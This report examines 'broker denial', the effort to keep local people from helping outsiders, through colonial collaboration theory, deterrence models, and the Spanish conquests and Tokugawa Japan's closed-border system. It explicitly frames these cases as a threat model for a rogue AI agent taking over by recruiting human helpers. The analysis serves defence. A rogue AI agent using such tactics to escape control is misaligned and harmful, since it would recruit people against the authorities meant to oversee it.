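# Denying outsiders local brokers as a defense against conquest and AI takeover

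## Why outsiders need local helpers and how the help can be cut off

Broker denial is any measure meant to keep members of a society from serving an outsider who seeks power or resources there. The outsider may be an invading army, a trading company or a hostile government. Since 2020, writers have drawn on the story of the conquistadors to argue that it may also be an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An AI agent is rogue if it acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it.

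Outsiders of every kind tend to arrive without something they need, such as the local language, soldiers, a loan, a legal name or physical labor. They get it from local brokers, who are members of the society. Rulers have tried for centuries to stop brokers from helping outsiders, and governments and banks still try. Do these efforts stop outsiders or only slow them down?

The case of Ghulam Husain Khan suggests that cutting off local help may not be simple. Khan had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, as his forefathers had, and in the 1770s he offered his services to the British. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, recounts that he described how East India Company officials drained Bengal of its wealth through misgovernment and corruption, and that he expected the British to stay ignorant of Indian customs. He worked for them anyway, at a time when the Mughal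 Empire was in decline and could no longer give a man of his training the old rewards or, presumably, do much to punish him for leaving.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In *Non-European foundations of European imperialism*, the British historian Ronald Robinson (1972) argued that local collaboration explains both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" managed to manipulate the societies of Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded the Europeans to leave.

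Brewer's *Marxist Theories of Imperialism* sets out the argument that imperial governments preferred manipulating a country to governing it because they wanted the largest return for the least money and risk. To manipulate a country, they needed people there who already had influence. White settlers were best suited because they shared Europe's culture and wanted to trade with it. Most of Africa and Asia had too few settlers, so the Europeans turned to ruling families and local notables. These people had to keep one bargain with the Europeans and, at the same time, another with the interests and institutions of their own society, which Xypolia's *Divide et Impera* describes as the two levels of the theory. A chief who conceded too much to the Europeans could lose his followers, and the Europeans would then have no use for him.

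European pressure tended to destabilize the local politics that the bargains depended on. When the bargains collapsed, the Europeans had to either leave or take over the government themselves. If they took over, they still depended on local people for most of the empire's personnel and money. Xypolia puts the population under British rule at more than 450 million at the empire's height, between 1870 and 1914. Local recruits made up most of the army and the colonial services, and local taxes paid for most of the administration.

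Colonial officials said much the same about their own work. Frederick Lugard, a British governor in Africa, reported that people generally approved of ruling subject peoples through their own chiefs and disagreed only about the method. Robert Delavignette, a French official quoted by the South African writer Ruth First, thought that a colonial general had so few troops that he had to find both manpower and knowledge in the country he was conquering.

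It is less clear whether refusing to collaborate protects a society. According to Brewer, Europeans annexed territory reluctantly, after informal arrangements had broken down, so a refusal could bring on the conquest it aimed to prevent. Xypolia draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory, since Britain made a colony of India, where it had collaborators, and kept to informal influence in China and Japan, where it had none. Both can be right if refusal comes in degrees. A ruler who breaks off a bargain while his soldiers, tax collectors and rivals remain for hire gives the outsider a motive to take over and leaves it the means. If hardly anybody will serve, the outsider loses the means as well. Robinson describes such splits as normal, with a rival elite tending to collaborate when the ruling elite chose to resist.

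Brewer objects that Robinson took Europe's drive to expand, and its economic and military lead, for granted. That lead varied over time, and a change in it could make conquest easier or harder even if the brokers behaved exactly as before. The related idea of "informal empire", British influence without British sovereignty, has been more contested. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) traces decades of dispute over whether such influence should be called empire at all. That dispute doesn't affect the narrower claim that small numbers of foreigners needed local help. Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, though that is also a reason to trust it.

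Bührer and colleagues object to the word "collaboration", which Robinson could use neutrally but readers in countries that the Nazis occupied cannot. In this report, a collaborator is a broker who knowingly serves an outsider against the wishes of the society's own authorities. Many brokers do not fit this definition, because the authorities approved of the arrangement or had made it themselves. Others had little choice. Bührer and colleagues note that colonial states usually responded with violence when cooperation failed. A helper might therefore face threats from both sides.

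### What brokers supply, and three ways to withhold it

In most encounters, outsiders first need help with language and information. A good interpreter translates, but also knows who hates whom, which taxes a district can bear and what a ruler will take as an insult. Outsiders also need local soldiers, and have needed more of them than any other kind of helper. Finally, they need credit and supplies, such as money that local merchants will accept, food, animals and ships.

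Outsiders also need legal standing, which is easier to overlook. It covers whatever makes their presence and dealings valid in local eyes, from a ruler's permission to trade to a name on a lease or a bank account. The British diplomats who came to Hyderabad, in southern India, from about 1779 had to get it from the Nizam, who ruled there. Bührer and colleagues describe how his court saw them as potential clients or at best auxiliaries. The diplomats had to follow Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy. In return for legal standing, the Nizam required troops to use against his Indian enemies. He was both a broker for the British and a customer for their troops, and nobody in Hyderabad had the authority to forbid the deal.

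Last comes physical labor: carrying, building, cooking, and for an AI agent without a body almost anything that takes hands.

Authorities can cut off this help in three main ways. They can punish the helpers. They can restrict credit, by forbidding loans to the outsider or by pressuring the few people able to make them. They can also require proof of identity from anyone seeking work, lodging or an account. Modern know-your-customer (KYC) rules, for example, require banks to establish who a customer is before serving them.

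Penalties, identity checks and credit controls affect different people. A penalty can deter someone who knows whom the work serves and is deciding whether to do it. An identity check can also affect brokers who do not know whom or what purpose their work serves and might refuse if told. Credit controls work indirectly, since an outsider without money cannot pay its other helpers. An outsider that lives by plunder, or rewards helpers with promises of future office, may not need a lender.

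### When a broker refuses

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to a broker, and with everything counted in money, the simplest version is that the broker refuses when

p × F > w

where w is the outsider's pay, F the penalty and p the chance of suffering it. Suppose the pay is $500, the penalty $50,000 and the chance of punishment 2%. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, twice the pay, and the broker refuses. The break-even chance is 1%. Below that, the job is worth taking.

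Strictly, w is the pay beyond what the broker could earn from honest work. If the broker could earn $200 elsewhere in the same hours, the outsider's net offer is $300, and a 0.6% chance of punishment is enough to cancel it. Poverty helps the outsider because a poor broker gives up less honest income by accepting. A threat from the outsider also helps, because it adds the harm avoided to the value of accepting.

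The outsider can also raise its offer. The same broker accepts at $1,500, so the penalty acts as a tax on the outsider's hiring. Whether the extra cost matters depends on how rich the outsider is and how many people it has to pay.

A 2% chance of losing $50,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000 have the same expected loss, but Becker showed that they are equivalent only for someone indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk fear the larger, rarer penalty more, while those who enjoy risk respond more to the likelihood of being caught. Catching people also takes police and courts, whereas writing a harsher penalty into a decree costs a government almost nothing. Becker thought this was a promising explanation of why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but convicted seldom. A death sentence in an old edict is therefore weak evidence that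 people feared it.

Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In a randomized trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people pay overdue fines. Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, also ranks certainty far above punishment, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and adds little independent evidence. All of this research concerns offenders in modern courts, and it may not fully apply to a village interpreter under an emperor.

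One reason Nagin gives for why the certainty of being caught matters probably does apply to local helpers. People who are arrested lose the good opinion of family and friends and their place in the community, whatever the court then decides. A helper whose neighbors think he is a traitor may lose more that way than through any fine.

He also points out that p is the product of separate probabilities. If the authorities discover one helper in ten and convict one in five of those they discover, p is 2%. It is lower still where a prosecutor must also prove what the helper knew. Brokers act on their own estimate of p, so one who puts the 2% risk at 0.5% sees an expected penalty of $250 and takes the $500. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, treats the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important influence on what people do, but reports that researchers regard deterrence as a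 costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

### Crowds and chokepoints

So far the outsider has faced one broker. Usually it can ask around. If each of n people would independently help with probability q, the chance that at least one will is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q) is the chance that a given person refuses, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n people refuse. If q is 0.5% and n is 1,000, the chance that everyone refuses is about 0.7%, so the outsider finds a helper about 99% of the time even though each person is very unlikely to help.

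Harsher penalties do surprisingly little. With a thousand possible providers, halving q to 0.25% still leaves about a 92% chance that at least one helps, and cutting it to 0.05%, a tenth of its first value, leaves about 39%. With only five possible providers, each as reluctant as the original thousand, the chance is 2.5% even without a law against helping. It therefore makes sense to work on a chokepoint, a service that many must use and few provide, so that the providers can refuse someone access. Large loans have often been such a service, but carrying messages never has.

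The formula gives the chance that at least one helper exists, which may be enough for an outsider that needs an interpreter. Raising an army takes many helpers. At q = 0.5%, the expected number of willing people in the thousand is five, and the chance of finding at least ten is only about 3%. Halving q greatly reduces that chance.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that people decide independently. People watch each other, share rumors and obey the same priests. Suppose that half the time a public execution or a wave of patriotic feeling makes everyone refuse, and that otherwise each person helps with probability 1%. The average willingness is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one helper falls from 99% to about 50%. Similarly, a thousand branches of one bank under one compliance office act more like one decision-maker than a thousand. These influences can also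 help the outsider, since a first recruit may bring in cousins or show that nothing bad happens to people who take the money.

The outsider must also find its helper, and it risks being reported each time it asks someone. Suppose each person it asks agrees with probability 0.5%, reports it with probability 5%, and otherwise walks away. The chance that it finds a helper before someone reports it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9%. If a single report is enough to ruin the outsider, rewarding informers may work better than punishing helpers, but that advantage disappears when the outsider can withstand being reported, as an army can.

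### Reading the record

The same questions apply to cases from Mexico in 1519 to the present: what help did the outsider need, who could withhold it, what replaced it, and what else explains the outcome? The outcomes fall into five categories.

- Stopped: the outsider failed or gave up, and the lack of brokers was a main reason.
- Slowed: it got what it wanted, later than it otherwise would have.
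- Made costlier: it paid more for the same result, in money, lives or risk.
- Displaced: it switched to another broker or another method once one was closed.
- No effect: it carried on much as before.

They overlap, since an outsider that has to switch brokers has usually paid something for the switch.

Disease, weapons, civil war, distance or an outsider's fading interest may explain a result that a chronicler credited to a ban on helping outsiders. Robinson's explanation of the end of empire has this difficulty. Bargains with local collaborators broke down after 1940 as nationalist movements grew, but the European powers were also losing ground to the United States and the Soviet Union in those years, and the dates alone cannot separate the two causes. Causation can also run the other way. Nagin faults the deterrence studies of the 1960s and 1970s for ignoring that crime rates affect punishments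 as well as the reverse. Similarly, rulers may decree death for helping foreigners because many people are already doing it, in which case the harshest laws would appear where collaboration is most common.

Relying on famous cases can also mislead. Bührer and colleagues warn that European sources predominate and carry imperial prejudices. Those sources are also fullest where Europeans won. An expedition that found no interpreter, ran out of food and sailed home may have left only a few lines in a ship's log, so some of the successes of broker denial are hidden. A list of conquests will also show local brokers throughout, even if the failed expeditions had just as many.

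## Mexico and Peru, 1519 to 1537: failed attempts to deny the Spanish their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, or Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro set out to take Peru in 1532 with fewer than 200. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has cited both conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Cortés and Pizarro depended on local helpers at almost every stage, and rulers in both countries noticed this and tried to deny them that help.

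### Malintzin and the chain of interpreters

In March 1519 one of Cortés's interpreters, a man from Yucatán named Melchorejo, deserted in Tabasco. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, reports in his memoir (available in English from Project Gutenberg) that Melchorejo told the Tabascans to attack day and night because the Spaniards were few. They attacked and lost, and then sacrificed him. His desertion did the Spanish little harm because they already had another interpreter, Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had learned a Maya language as a slave in Yucatán.

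The beaten Tabascan chiefs then gave Cortés twenty women as a peace present. One of them was Malintzin, whom the Spanish called Doña Marina. By Díaz's account she came from a ruling family, which had given her away as a girl so that her half-brother could inherit. She spoke both the Maya of Tabasco and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. She could now translate a Mexica envoy's words into Maya for Aguilar, who could translate them into Spanish for Cortés. When envoys came from the Totonacs, a coastal people under Mexica rule, neither interpreter understood them. Malintzin asked whether any of them knew Nahuatl, and the two who did interpreted for the others.

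The only other Nahuatl speaker with the expedition had explained himself to Cortés partly by signs. Díaz thought the Spanish would never have understood the Mexica without Malintzin. She also told Cortés what people were saying among themselves. Nguyen, in *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest of Mexico*, credits her with exposing a plot to ambush the Spanish at the city of Cholula, although other historians doubt there was a plot.

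She is the clearest case of an irreplaceable broker, but nobody tried to withhold her. The Tabascans who gave her away could not have known how useful she would be, and Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, did not control them.

### The empty camp and the tax collectors

During the Spaniards' first weeks on the coast, Moctezuma's officials had huts built for them and sent them fowl, maize bread and gold, but politely refused Cortés's requests to visit the capital. Then the deliveries dwindled, and one morning everyone who had been supplying the camp was gone. Díaz later learned that Moctezuma had forbidden all dealings with Cortés.

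This came closer to working than anything else the Mexica tried. The expedition's cassava bread was full of worms, and soldiers were paying sailors in gold to catch them fish. Thirty-five men had died of wounds, sickness or hunger. A large faction, loyal to the governor of Cuba who had sent the expedition, wanted to sail home. When Cortés sent a hundred men inland for food, they found well-stocked villages but only two people to help carry the supplies.

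The Totonac envoys arrived three days after the Mexica left, and said they would have come sooner if the Mexica had not been there. By withdrawing his own people, Moctezuma had removed those who kept his discontented subjects away from the Spanish. The Totonac town of Cempoala soon fed the whole Spanish force and lent it four hundred porters.

Moctezuma still had a hold on the Totonacs because they were terrified of him. When five of his tax collectors arrived in the nearby town of Quiahuiztlan, the chiefs turned pale and hurried to serve them dinner. The collectors berated them for receiving the Spanish without permission and demanded at least twenty people for sacrifice. Cortés talked the chiefs into seizing the collectors, tying them to poles and refusing further tribute.

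The chiefs then wanted to kill the prisoners so that nobody could report the arrests to Tenochtitlan. Cortés forbade it. That night he secretly freed two of them and sent them to tell Moctezuma that he had known nothing about the arrests. A penalty for helping an outsider deters only people who can still avoid it. Once Moctezuma had learned of the arrests, the Totonacs could expect punishment whether or not they kept helping the Spanish, who were now their only apparent protection.

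### Why Tlaxcala changed sides

Moctezuma had no such hold on Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had resisted the Mexica for decades. At first it fought the Spanish of its own accord. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, describes how Tlaxcalan troops drew Cortés into ambushes in September 1519 and then tried a night attack, when darkness would spoil the Spaniards' aim. Within weeks Cortés was down to about 250 Spaniards (not all of them fit), ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred native warriors, and he was running out of food and ammunition. Hassig thinks Cortés would inevitably have been defeated if the war had gone on.

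Tlaxcala's rulers chose to end the fighting with the Spanish. Their losses were high, and they had seen what Spanish weapons did to a massed formation. Armies in central Mexico fought with similar weapons and tactics, so breaking an enemy's line was very hard. A few hundred Spaniards could open a gap for a large Tlaxcalan army to attack through. This made them valuable allies for a state that the Mexica had nearly surrounded.

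Tlaxcala's leaders were also quarrelling among themselves. Xicotencatl the Younger, the commanding general, came from one of the two leading provinces. Maxixcatl, who ruled the other, stood to lose if his rival won a famous victory over the Spanish. The council ordered Xicotencatl to stop fighting, but he ignored the order until Maxixcatl's commander and an allied city withdrew their troops. Hassig thinks the argument over the Spanish was mostly about who would dominate Tlaxcala.

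The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* that allies gave the Spanish tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to retreat to. Chroniclers put one Tlaxcalan army of 1521 at 60,000 men, and a second army marched separately. These figures are shaky, because Spanish writers had a motive to play down their allies' role, while the Tlaxcalans, who later petitioned the Spanish king for privileges, had a motive to exaggerate it. But nobody seriously disputes that the allies greatly outnumbered the Spanish. Tlaxcalans also cut the timber for thirteen small warships, and porters carried the parts on their backs to the lake around Tenochtitlan.

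### The Mexica look for allies, 1520

The best chance to separate the Spanish from their allies came in the summer of 1520. The Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, and by the time he reached Tlaxcala, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans were dead. Some of his men wanted to keep going to the coast. According to Memórica's *De Tlaxcala a Xochimilco*, they feared their allies would turn on them now that the Spanish were weak.

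Cuitlahuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma, appealed to Tlaxcala to abandon the Spanish. According to later accounts, the Mexica offered to split their empire with Tlaxcala. Xicotencatl argued for dropping the Spanish and lost again, but the council increased its demands on Cortés, asking for lordship over three nearby cities. Hassig takes this as a sign that the debate was closer than the chroniclers admit. The Mexica offer may have been the more generous one, but it came from the state that had been trying to conquer Tlaxcala for decades, and nobody could have enforced it once the Spanish were dead.

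The Mexica had the same trouble with the Tarascans, whose empire lay to the west in Michoacán. *Michoacán en 1520* (Martínez Baracs 2020) describes a state that the Mexica had never defeated. They had last tried in about 1517. The fullest account of the Mexica appeal for help is in the *Relaciones de Michoacán*, which the Franciscan friar Alcalá compiled from Tarascan informants and completed in 1541. Ten envoys brought turquoise, green feathers and gold-rimmed shields, and asked the ruler, Zuangua, to send his sons with an army. Zuangua's lords had heard that the envoys had come to seize them, so they wore old cloaks to the meeting to avoid being recognized.

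Zuangua replied that his troops were away and sent four interpreters to find out whether the story was true. The Mexica took them up a mountain, showed them the plain where the Spanish were and proposed that the two armies attack from different directions. By the time the interpreters came home, Zuangua believed the invaders were real. He still refused to join the attack because he did not trust the Mexica and thought they might sell his men to the Spanish.

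Paredes Martínez (2023), in *Los tarascos rivales de Tenochtitlan*, counts further embassies, which ended with the Tarascans sacrificing the envoys. He also warns that the informants, speaking some twenty years later, mixed the visits up. They name Moctezuma as the sender, but the heavy fighting that the envoys describe fits 1520 better than 1519, so Cuitlahuac may have sent at least one of these missions. In either case, the Mexica had moved from forbidding alliances to competing with Cortés for allies, and he had a much shorter history of wronging the people he approached than they did.

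In the spring of 1521 Xicotencatl brought his army to join the siege of Tenochtitlan, reportedly deserted that night, and was hanged by Cortés. Hassig doubts the usual story that he was a traitor plotting with the Mexica. Cortés never mentions the desertion or the hanging, and the detailed account dates from decades later. Maxixcatl had died of smallpox four months earlier, leaving a boy in his place, and Xicotencatl took no recorded step against the alliance in those months. Hassig suspects that Cortés, encouraged by the rival commander who benefited, killed Xicotencatl because he might one day have withdrawn Tlaxcala's support.

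Many other native contingents went home unpunished after the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards in a single battle on June 30, 1521. That victory deprived the Spanish of more allies than two years of orders and embassies had, but it came too late to save Tenochtitlan.

### Manco Inca turns against the Spanish

Pizarro arrived in Peru just after Atahualpa had defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war over the Inca throne. Peoples who had suffered under Atahualpa had reason to welcome his enemies. The Cañari, in what is now Ecuador, had backed Huáscar, and Atahualpa had massacred them for it. The Huanca, whose home in the Mantaro valley had been occupied by Atahualpa's army, gave the Spanish food, porters and soldiers. They kept count of what they gave on knotted cords so that they could later claim a reward.

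After Pizarro seized and killed Atahualpa, the most useful broker was Manco Inca, a prince not yet twenty who had survived Atahualpa's purge of rival royals. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*, Pizarro chose him as a puppet ruler, and Manco at first let the Spanish use his army against Atahualpa's forces. His coronation oath made him a client of Spain, though he believed he would still rule independently. The Spanish soon stripped the royal clans of their property, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*.

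Manco broke with the Spanish in 1536. He was the person best placed to deny them local brokers, and he organized the attempt well. According to HistoryNet, he gathered between 100,000 and 200,000 men around Cuzco, the Inca capital, before the Spanish realized a revolt was coming. The garrison consisted of 196 Spaniards, 86 of them mounted, along with a handful of African and Morisco slaves and some 500 Cañari and Chachapoya allies.

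The few who stayed with the Spanish gave them important help. When Manco's men toppled a wall onto a group of horsemen, native auxiliaries fought off the attackers and dragged the Spaniards clear. African slaves apparently put out the fire on the roof of a building where the Spanish were sheltering. Auxiliaries probably built the ladders for the assault on the fortress above the city, and they also climbed the walls. A second Inca army attacked Lima, and La Mula's *Manco Inca and the Resistance (September of 1536)* (2010), a short blog history, partly attributes its defeat to other native groups fighting for the Spanish. Manco gave up the siege of Cuzco in 1537, when another Spanish force returned from Chile.

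Manco's side also punished people who had helped the Spanish. Weapons and Warfare, a history site, describes a Spanish column that escaped an Inca army by night with its native women and servants, who wept in fear of what their countrymen would do to them if the Spanish died. Manco later marched against the Huanca and, by his son's account, had their chief idol dragged across the hills and thrown into a river. The Huanca stayed with the Spanish. As with the Totonacs, the threat was aimed at people who had already sided with the Spanish, and it gave them another reason to want the Spanish to win. An offer of pardon might have been more effective.

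### Did the allies decide it?

Older histories credited the conquests mainly to Spanish steel, guns, horses and nerve, and treated native allies as a resource that a clever commander used. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, takes a position between the old view and the new. He still asks how "a handful of adventurers" could subdue two empires, but he also thinks it hard to exaggerate the importance of internal divisions and resentment among subject peoples.

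Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) counts the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire as a myth. Restall and like-minded historians present the allies as people fighting their own war for their own ends. Carballo adds that a second myth arose in reply, in which the Tlaxcalans betrayed their people. But the Tlaxcalans belonged to no larger people that they could have betrayed. Tlaxcala's own rulers made the alliance, so its soldiers were brokers but not collaborators in the sense used here. They also expected a different outcome, because in their experience a victorious power took tribute and left local politics alone.

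Restall's side has the stronger case for Mexico, mainly because the Spanish had horses, steel and guns in September 1519 and were still losing. Hennessy notes that their advantage in weapons shrank as the shock wore off. Cannon were slow to reload, and horses were a burden in forests and narrow passes.

Disease cannot explain the alliances either, because smallpox spread through central Mexico in the autumn of 1520, after Tlaxcala had joined the Spanish and taken them back in after their defeat. The epidemic weakened Tenochtitlan before the final siege and killed Cuitlahuac. But it also killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's best friend in Tlaxcala, and Zuangua, who had refused to help the Mexica.

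Peru fits the newer view less well. According to HistoryNet, about 35 Spaniards and 2,000 to 4,000 of Manco's men had died in the fighting at Cuzco by the time the fortress fell. The Spaniards' armor and cavalry probably explain that gap, which is too large for their 500 auxiliaries to account for. Local help had mattered more in the years before, when Manco himself provided it.

### Who could have commanded the brokers?

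The obvious explanation for these failures is that no ruler had the loyalty of everyone the Spanish might recruit, and most of the Mexican evidence supports it. The local people at the coastal camp answered to Moctezuma and left overnight when he ordered them to. The Totonacs obeyed him only out of fear, and the Tlaxcalans and Tarascans did not obey him at all. We would expect such divisions from Robinson's theory of collaboration.

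Manco's revolt suggests that his people's loyalty was not enough to deny the Spanish allies. He could secretly call up at least 100,000 men, but the Spanish in Cuzco held out with the help of only 500 native allies. An outsider with a strong military advantage may need so few helpers that even a very popular ruler cannot keep all of them from joining.

Some peoples with no central ruler held out far longer than either empire. Hennessy points to Yucatán, where conquest took forty years of guerrilla war, and to the Araucanians of southern Chile, who remained unconquered until the 1880s. Terrain helped them, and so did horses once they had their own. But they also had no emperor for the Spanish to capture and no resentful tributaries to recruit. The nomadic Chichimecs of northern Mexico held out even though they threatened the silver mines at Zacatecas, which the Spanish wanted badly, so a lack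 of Spanish interest can't explain every such case. After forty years of war failed to subdue the Chichimecs, the Spanish made peace through conciliation.

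## Japan, 1587 to 1868: household registration and a closed border

In the mid-sixteenth century, Japan was about as divided as Mexico had been when Cortés landed. The shogun, in theory the country's military ruler, had lost control, and more than 200 lords, called daimyo, were fighting each other for land. Portuguese merchants first arrived in 1543 and Jesuit missionaries in 1549. Three successive warlords then reunited the country. The second, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered the missionaries to leave in 1587. The third, Tokugawa Ieyasu, founded a dynasty of shoguns that lasted until 1868 and built one of the most thorough systems on record for denying outsiders local brokers.

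### What the rulers feared

The Jesuits needed protection to preach, and many daimyo gave it because they hoped to attract Portuguese ships to their ports. *La intromisión de los jesuitas en la política japonesa* (González-Bolado, 2023) shows that the Jesuits also gave Christian lords cannon, ammunition, money and food for their wars. In 1579 they supplied lead and saltpeter to the lord of Arima, on the southern island of Kyushu, who then accepted baptism and had the Buddhist temples in his lands torn down. Other daimyo wondered whether a Christian lord would obey his overlord or his priest. They also doubted his promises, because he could no longer swear by the Buddhist and Shinto gods.

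Hideyoshi issued two edicts in 1587, both of which appear in Oregon State University's *Japan Encounters the West, 1587-1635*. The first left ordinary people free to become Christians but required the larger landholders to get permission, because Hideyoshi was worried about the few converts who could raise an army. The second gave the missionaries twenty days to leave but allowed trade to continue.

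Only three of the 113 missionaries left. Many of the others moved to the Amakusa islands, off Kyushu, where the governor was a Christian. One Jesuit wrote that they could do whatever they wanted there. Hideyoshi did not insist that they leave Japan because, according to Kouamé in *Sûden's Anti-Christian Edict*, he still needed the Jesuits as interpreters and middlemen in the Portuguese trade.

In 1596 a Spanish galleon, the San Felipe, was wrecked on the Japanese coast, and the local lord seized its cargo. Franciscan friars, who had come to Japan as envoys of the Spanish governor in Manila, asked for the goods back. Hideyoshi took this as a sign that Spain was planning an invasion and that the friars were helping to prepare it. In a well-known version of the story, the ship's pilot had boasted that Spain sent missionaries first and soldiers afterward. Hideyoshi had 26 Christians crucified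 at Nagasaki in 1597.

### How far the fear was justified

The friars did work for Manila. Vu Thanh (2016), in *The Role of the Franciscans in the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations*, describes how their leader, Pedro Bautista, sent the governor regular intelligence about threats to the Philippines. In the 1580s the Jesuit Alonso Sánchez had gone further, proposing to conquer China with an army that would include about 5,000 Japanese recruits. The Franciscan Martín de la Ascensión later drew up a plan to invade Japan itself with Japanese allies. In 1599 an anonymous Jesuit imagined a rich Spanish-Japanese city off the coast of Kyushu, which Lee and Padrón, in *A Spanish Utopian Island in Japan (1599)*, describe as a planned Spanish stronghold.

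None of these plans came close to happening. Vu Thanh calls the invasion schemes "glaringly unrealistic", and Alessandro Valignano, who supervised the Jesuit missions in Asia, wrote that foreigners could not control Japan. Philip II of Spain lost interest in conquering China after his Armada failed against England in 1588. Manila had more reason to fear Japan than the reverse. Hideyoshi demanded its submission in 1592, the year his armies invaded Korea.

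A revolt by Christian lords with Portuguese guns was a more realistic danger, but it too had mostly passed by January 1614, when Ieyasu banned Christianity nationwide. One leading Christian daimyo was already dead, and the expulsions that year removed the last of them. Kouamé suspects that Ieyasu wanted to please the Dutch and English, Spain's rivals, who could sell him weapons for his coming war against Hideyoshi's son, Hideyori. Her evidence is mainly the timing, since the English had opened a trading post just two months before the ban.

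Her theory would explain why the government enforced the ban so mildly at first. Senior officials ignored priests who posed as merchants. Missionary reports list 282 Japanese killed for their faith from 1614 to 1620, in a country with perhaps 300,000 Christians. But Hideyori's supporters included Christian samurai, so Ieyasu may have acted out of fear as well as calculation.

### How the system worked

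The government started with the priests. In 1614 it gathered most of the missionaries and some prominent Christian lords in Nagasaki and shipped them abroad. This was fairly easy because Japan had fewer than 150 Catholic clergy. In 1616 it restricted European traders to the ports of Nagasaki and Hirado, and in 1624 it expelled the Spanish.

The shogunate then closed the border to its own people. From 1633, anyone needed a license to leave. The edict of 1635 (translated in Vaporis 2012, *Regulating Foreign Relations*) set the death penalty for going abroad secretly and for coming home after living abroad. A Japanese Christian who had lived in Manila, spoke Spanish and Japanese, and had family in Japan would have made an excellent broker for Spain. The edict also barred samurai from buying foreign goods directly from the Chinese merchants in Nagasaki.

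Under the 1635 edict, informers could earn 100 pieces of silver for revealing where a high-ranking priest was hiding. The 1636 edict, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*, raised the reward for a priest to 200 or 300 pieces. A priest in hiding depended on many people for food, shelter and a congregation, and any one of them could end his mission by reporting him.

In 1637 peasants in Shimabara and Amakusa, many of them Christians, rebelled. After crushing the revolt, the shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and ordered officials to destroy any Portuguese ship that came back and behead everyone aboard. It accused Portugal of smuggling in priests and sending gifts to support Christians in hiding. But Vaporis points out that the shogunate expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch had assured it that they could replace the lost trade. It also warned Dutch and Chinese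 crews that if a ship carried a priest, everyone aboard would be guilty.

From 1641 the Dutch had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbor, and needed permission to leave it. They dealt with the Japanese through official interpreters, who passed the job down in their families. The shogunate employed these interpreters, which gave it control over translation. China later similarly confined European trade to licensed merchants at Canton.

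Registration covered the rest of the population. Every household had to belong to a Buddhist temple, which issued a certificate that its members were not Christians. The household head gave the certificate to a village official, who compiled the village register. According to Samurai Archives' *Shumon aratame*, household heads had to report every year that nobody in the family was a Christian. From 1671, local governors kept the full registers and sent one-page summaries to the central government. Temples also recorded births and deaths and held funerals. Suzuki compares this role to that of a census department.

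Households also belonged to groups of about five that were jointly responsible for their members' conduct. If one family sheltered a priest, its neighbors could be punished, so they had a reason to watch and report. In Becker's model, this raised the chance of being caught. The system may have worked poorly where a whole village had something to hide, because anyone who reported a neighbor risked exposing their own family.

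### Sidotti and the hidden Christians

The Italian priest Giovanni Battista Sidotti landed alone on the island of Yakushima, south of Kyushu, in October 1708. He had dressed as a samurai, in a kimono and topknot, but the authorities quickly caught him (Taipei Times, 2016). He had studied Japanese from books, but the local officials could not understand him, and neither could the interpreters or the Dutch in Nagasaki. The scholar Arai Hakuseki, who questioned him in Edo (now Tokyo), understood more than he had expected to.

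Officials kept Sidotti in a prison for Christians, where an elderly couple who had given up Christianity looked after him. When he tried to win them back to the faith, his jailers moved him to an underground cell, and he died there in 1714. *The Jesuits and the Church in History* describes him as the last European missionary to enter Japan before the 1850s.

Sidotti's capture is weak evidence that the registers worked. He looked foreign, hardly anyone could understand him, and he had no friends on the island to hide him. A villager could have spotted him without the registers. The system may have helped by ensuring that nobody was there to meet him. A century earlier, a priest landing in Kyushu could have gone to a Christian lord.

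The registers failed to identify hidden Christians around Nagasaki and on Amakusa, who belonged to Buddhist temples on paper while practicing Christianity in secret. In 1865, villagers from Urakami, near Nagasaki, visited a new church built for foreign residents and told its French priest that they shared his faith. Their community had kept its religion for more than two centuries, mostly without a priest. According to Samurai Archives, many people simply registered with the nearest temple, so the records are an unreliable guide to belief. Temple certificates, like modern identity checks, were better evidence of a person's identity than of their secret aims.

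But the hidden Christians were of no use to an outsider. Although the shogunate failed to find these potential brokers, it had cut them off from Rome, Spain and Portugal, and a foreign power could not recruit people it did not know existed.

### The Siebold affair

Philipp Franz von Siebold, the German physician to the Dutch on Dejima, taught Western medicine to Japanese students in Nagasaki. In 1826 he went to Edo with the Dutch and met Takahashi Kageyasu, the shogunate's official astronomer. Takahashi had supervised a survey of Japan's entire coastline and, according to Japan Search, set up the government's office for translating Dutch books.

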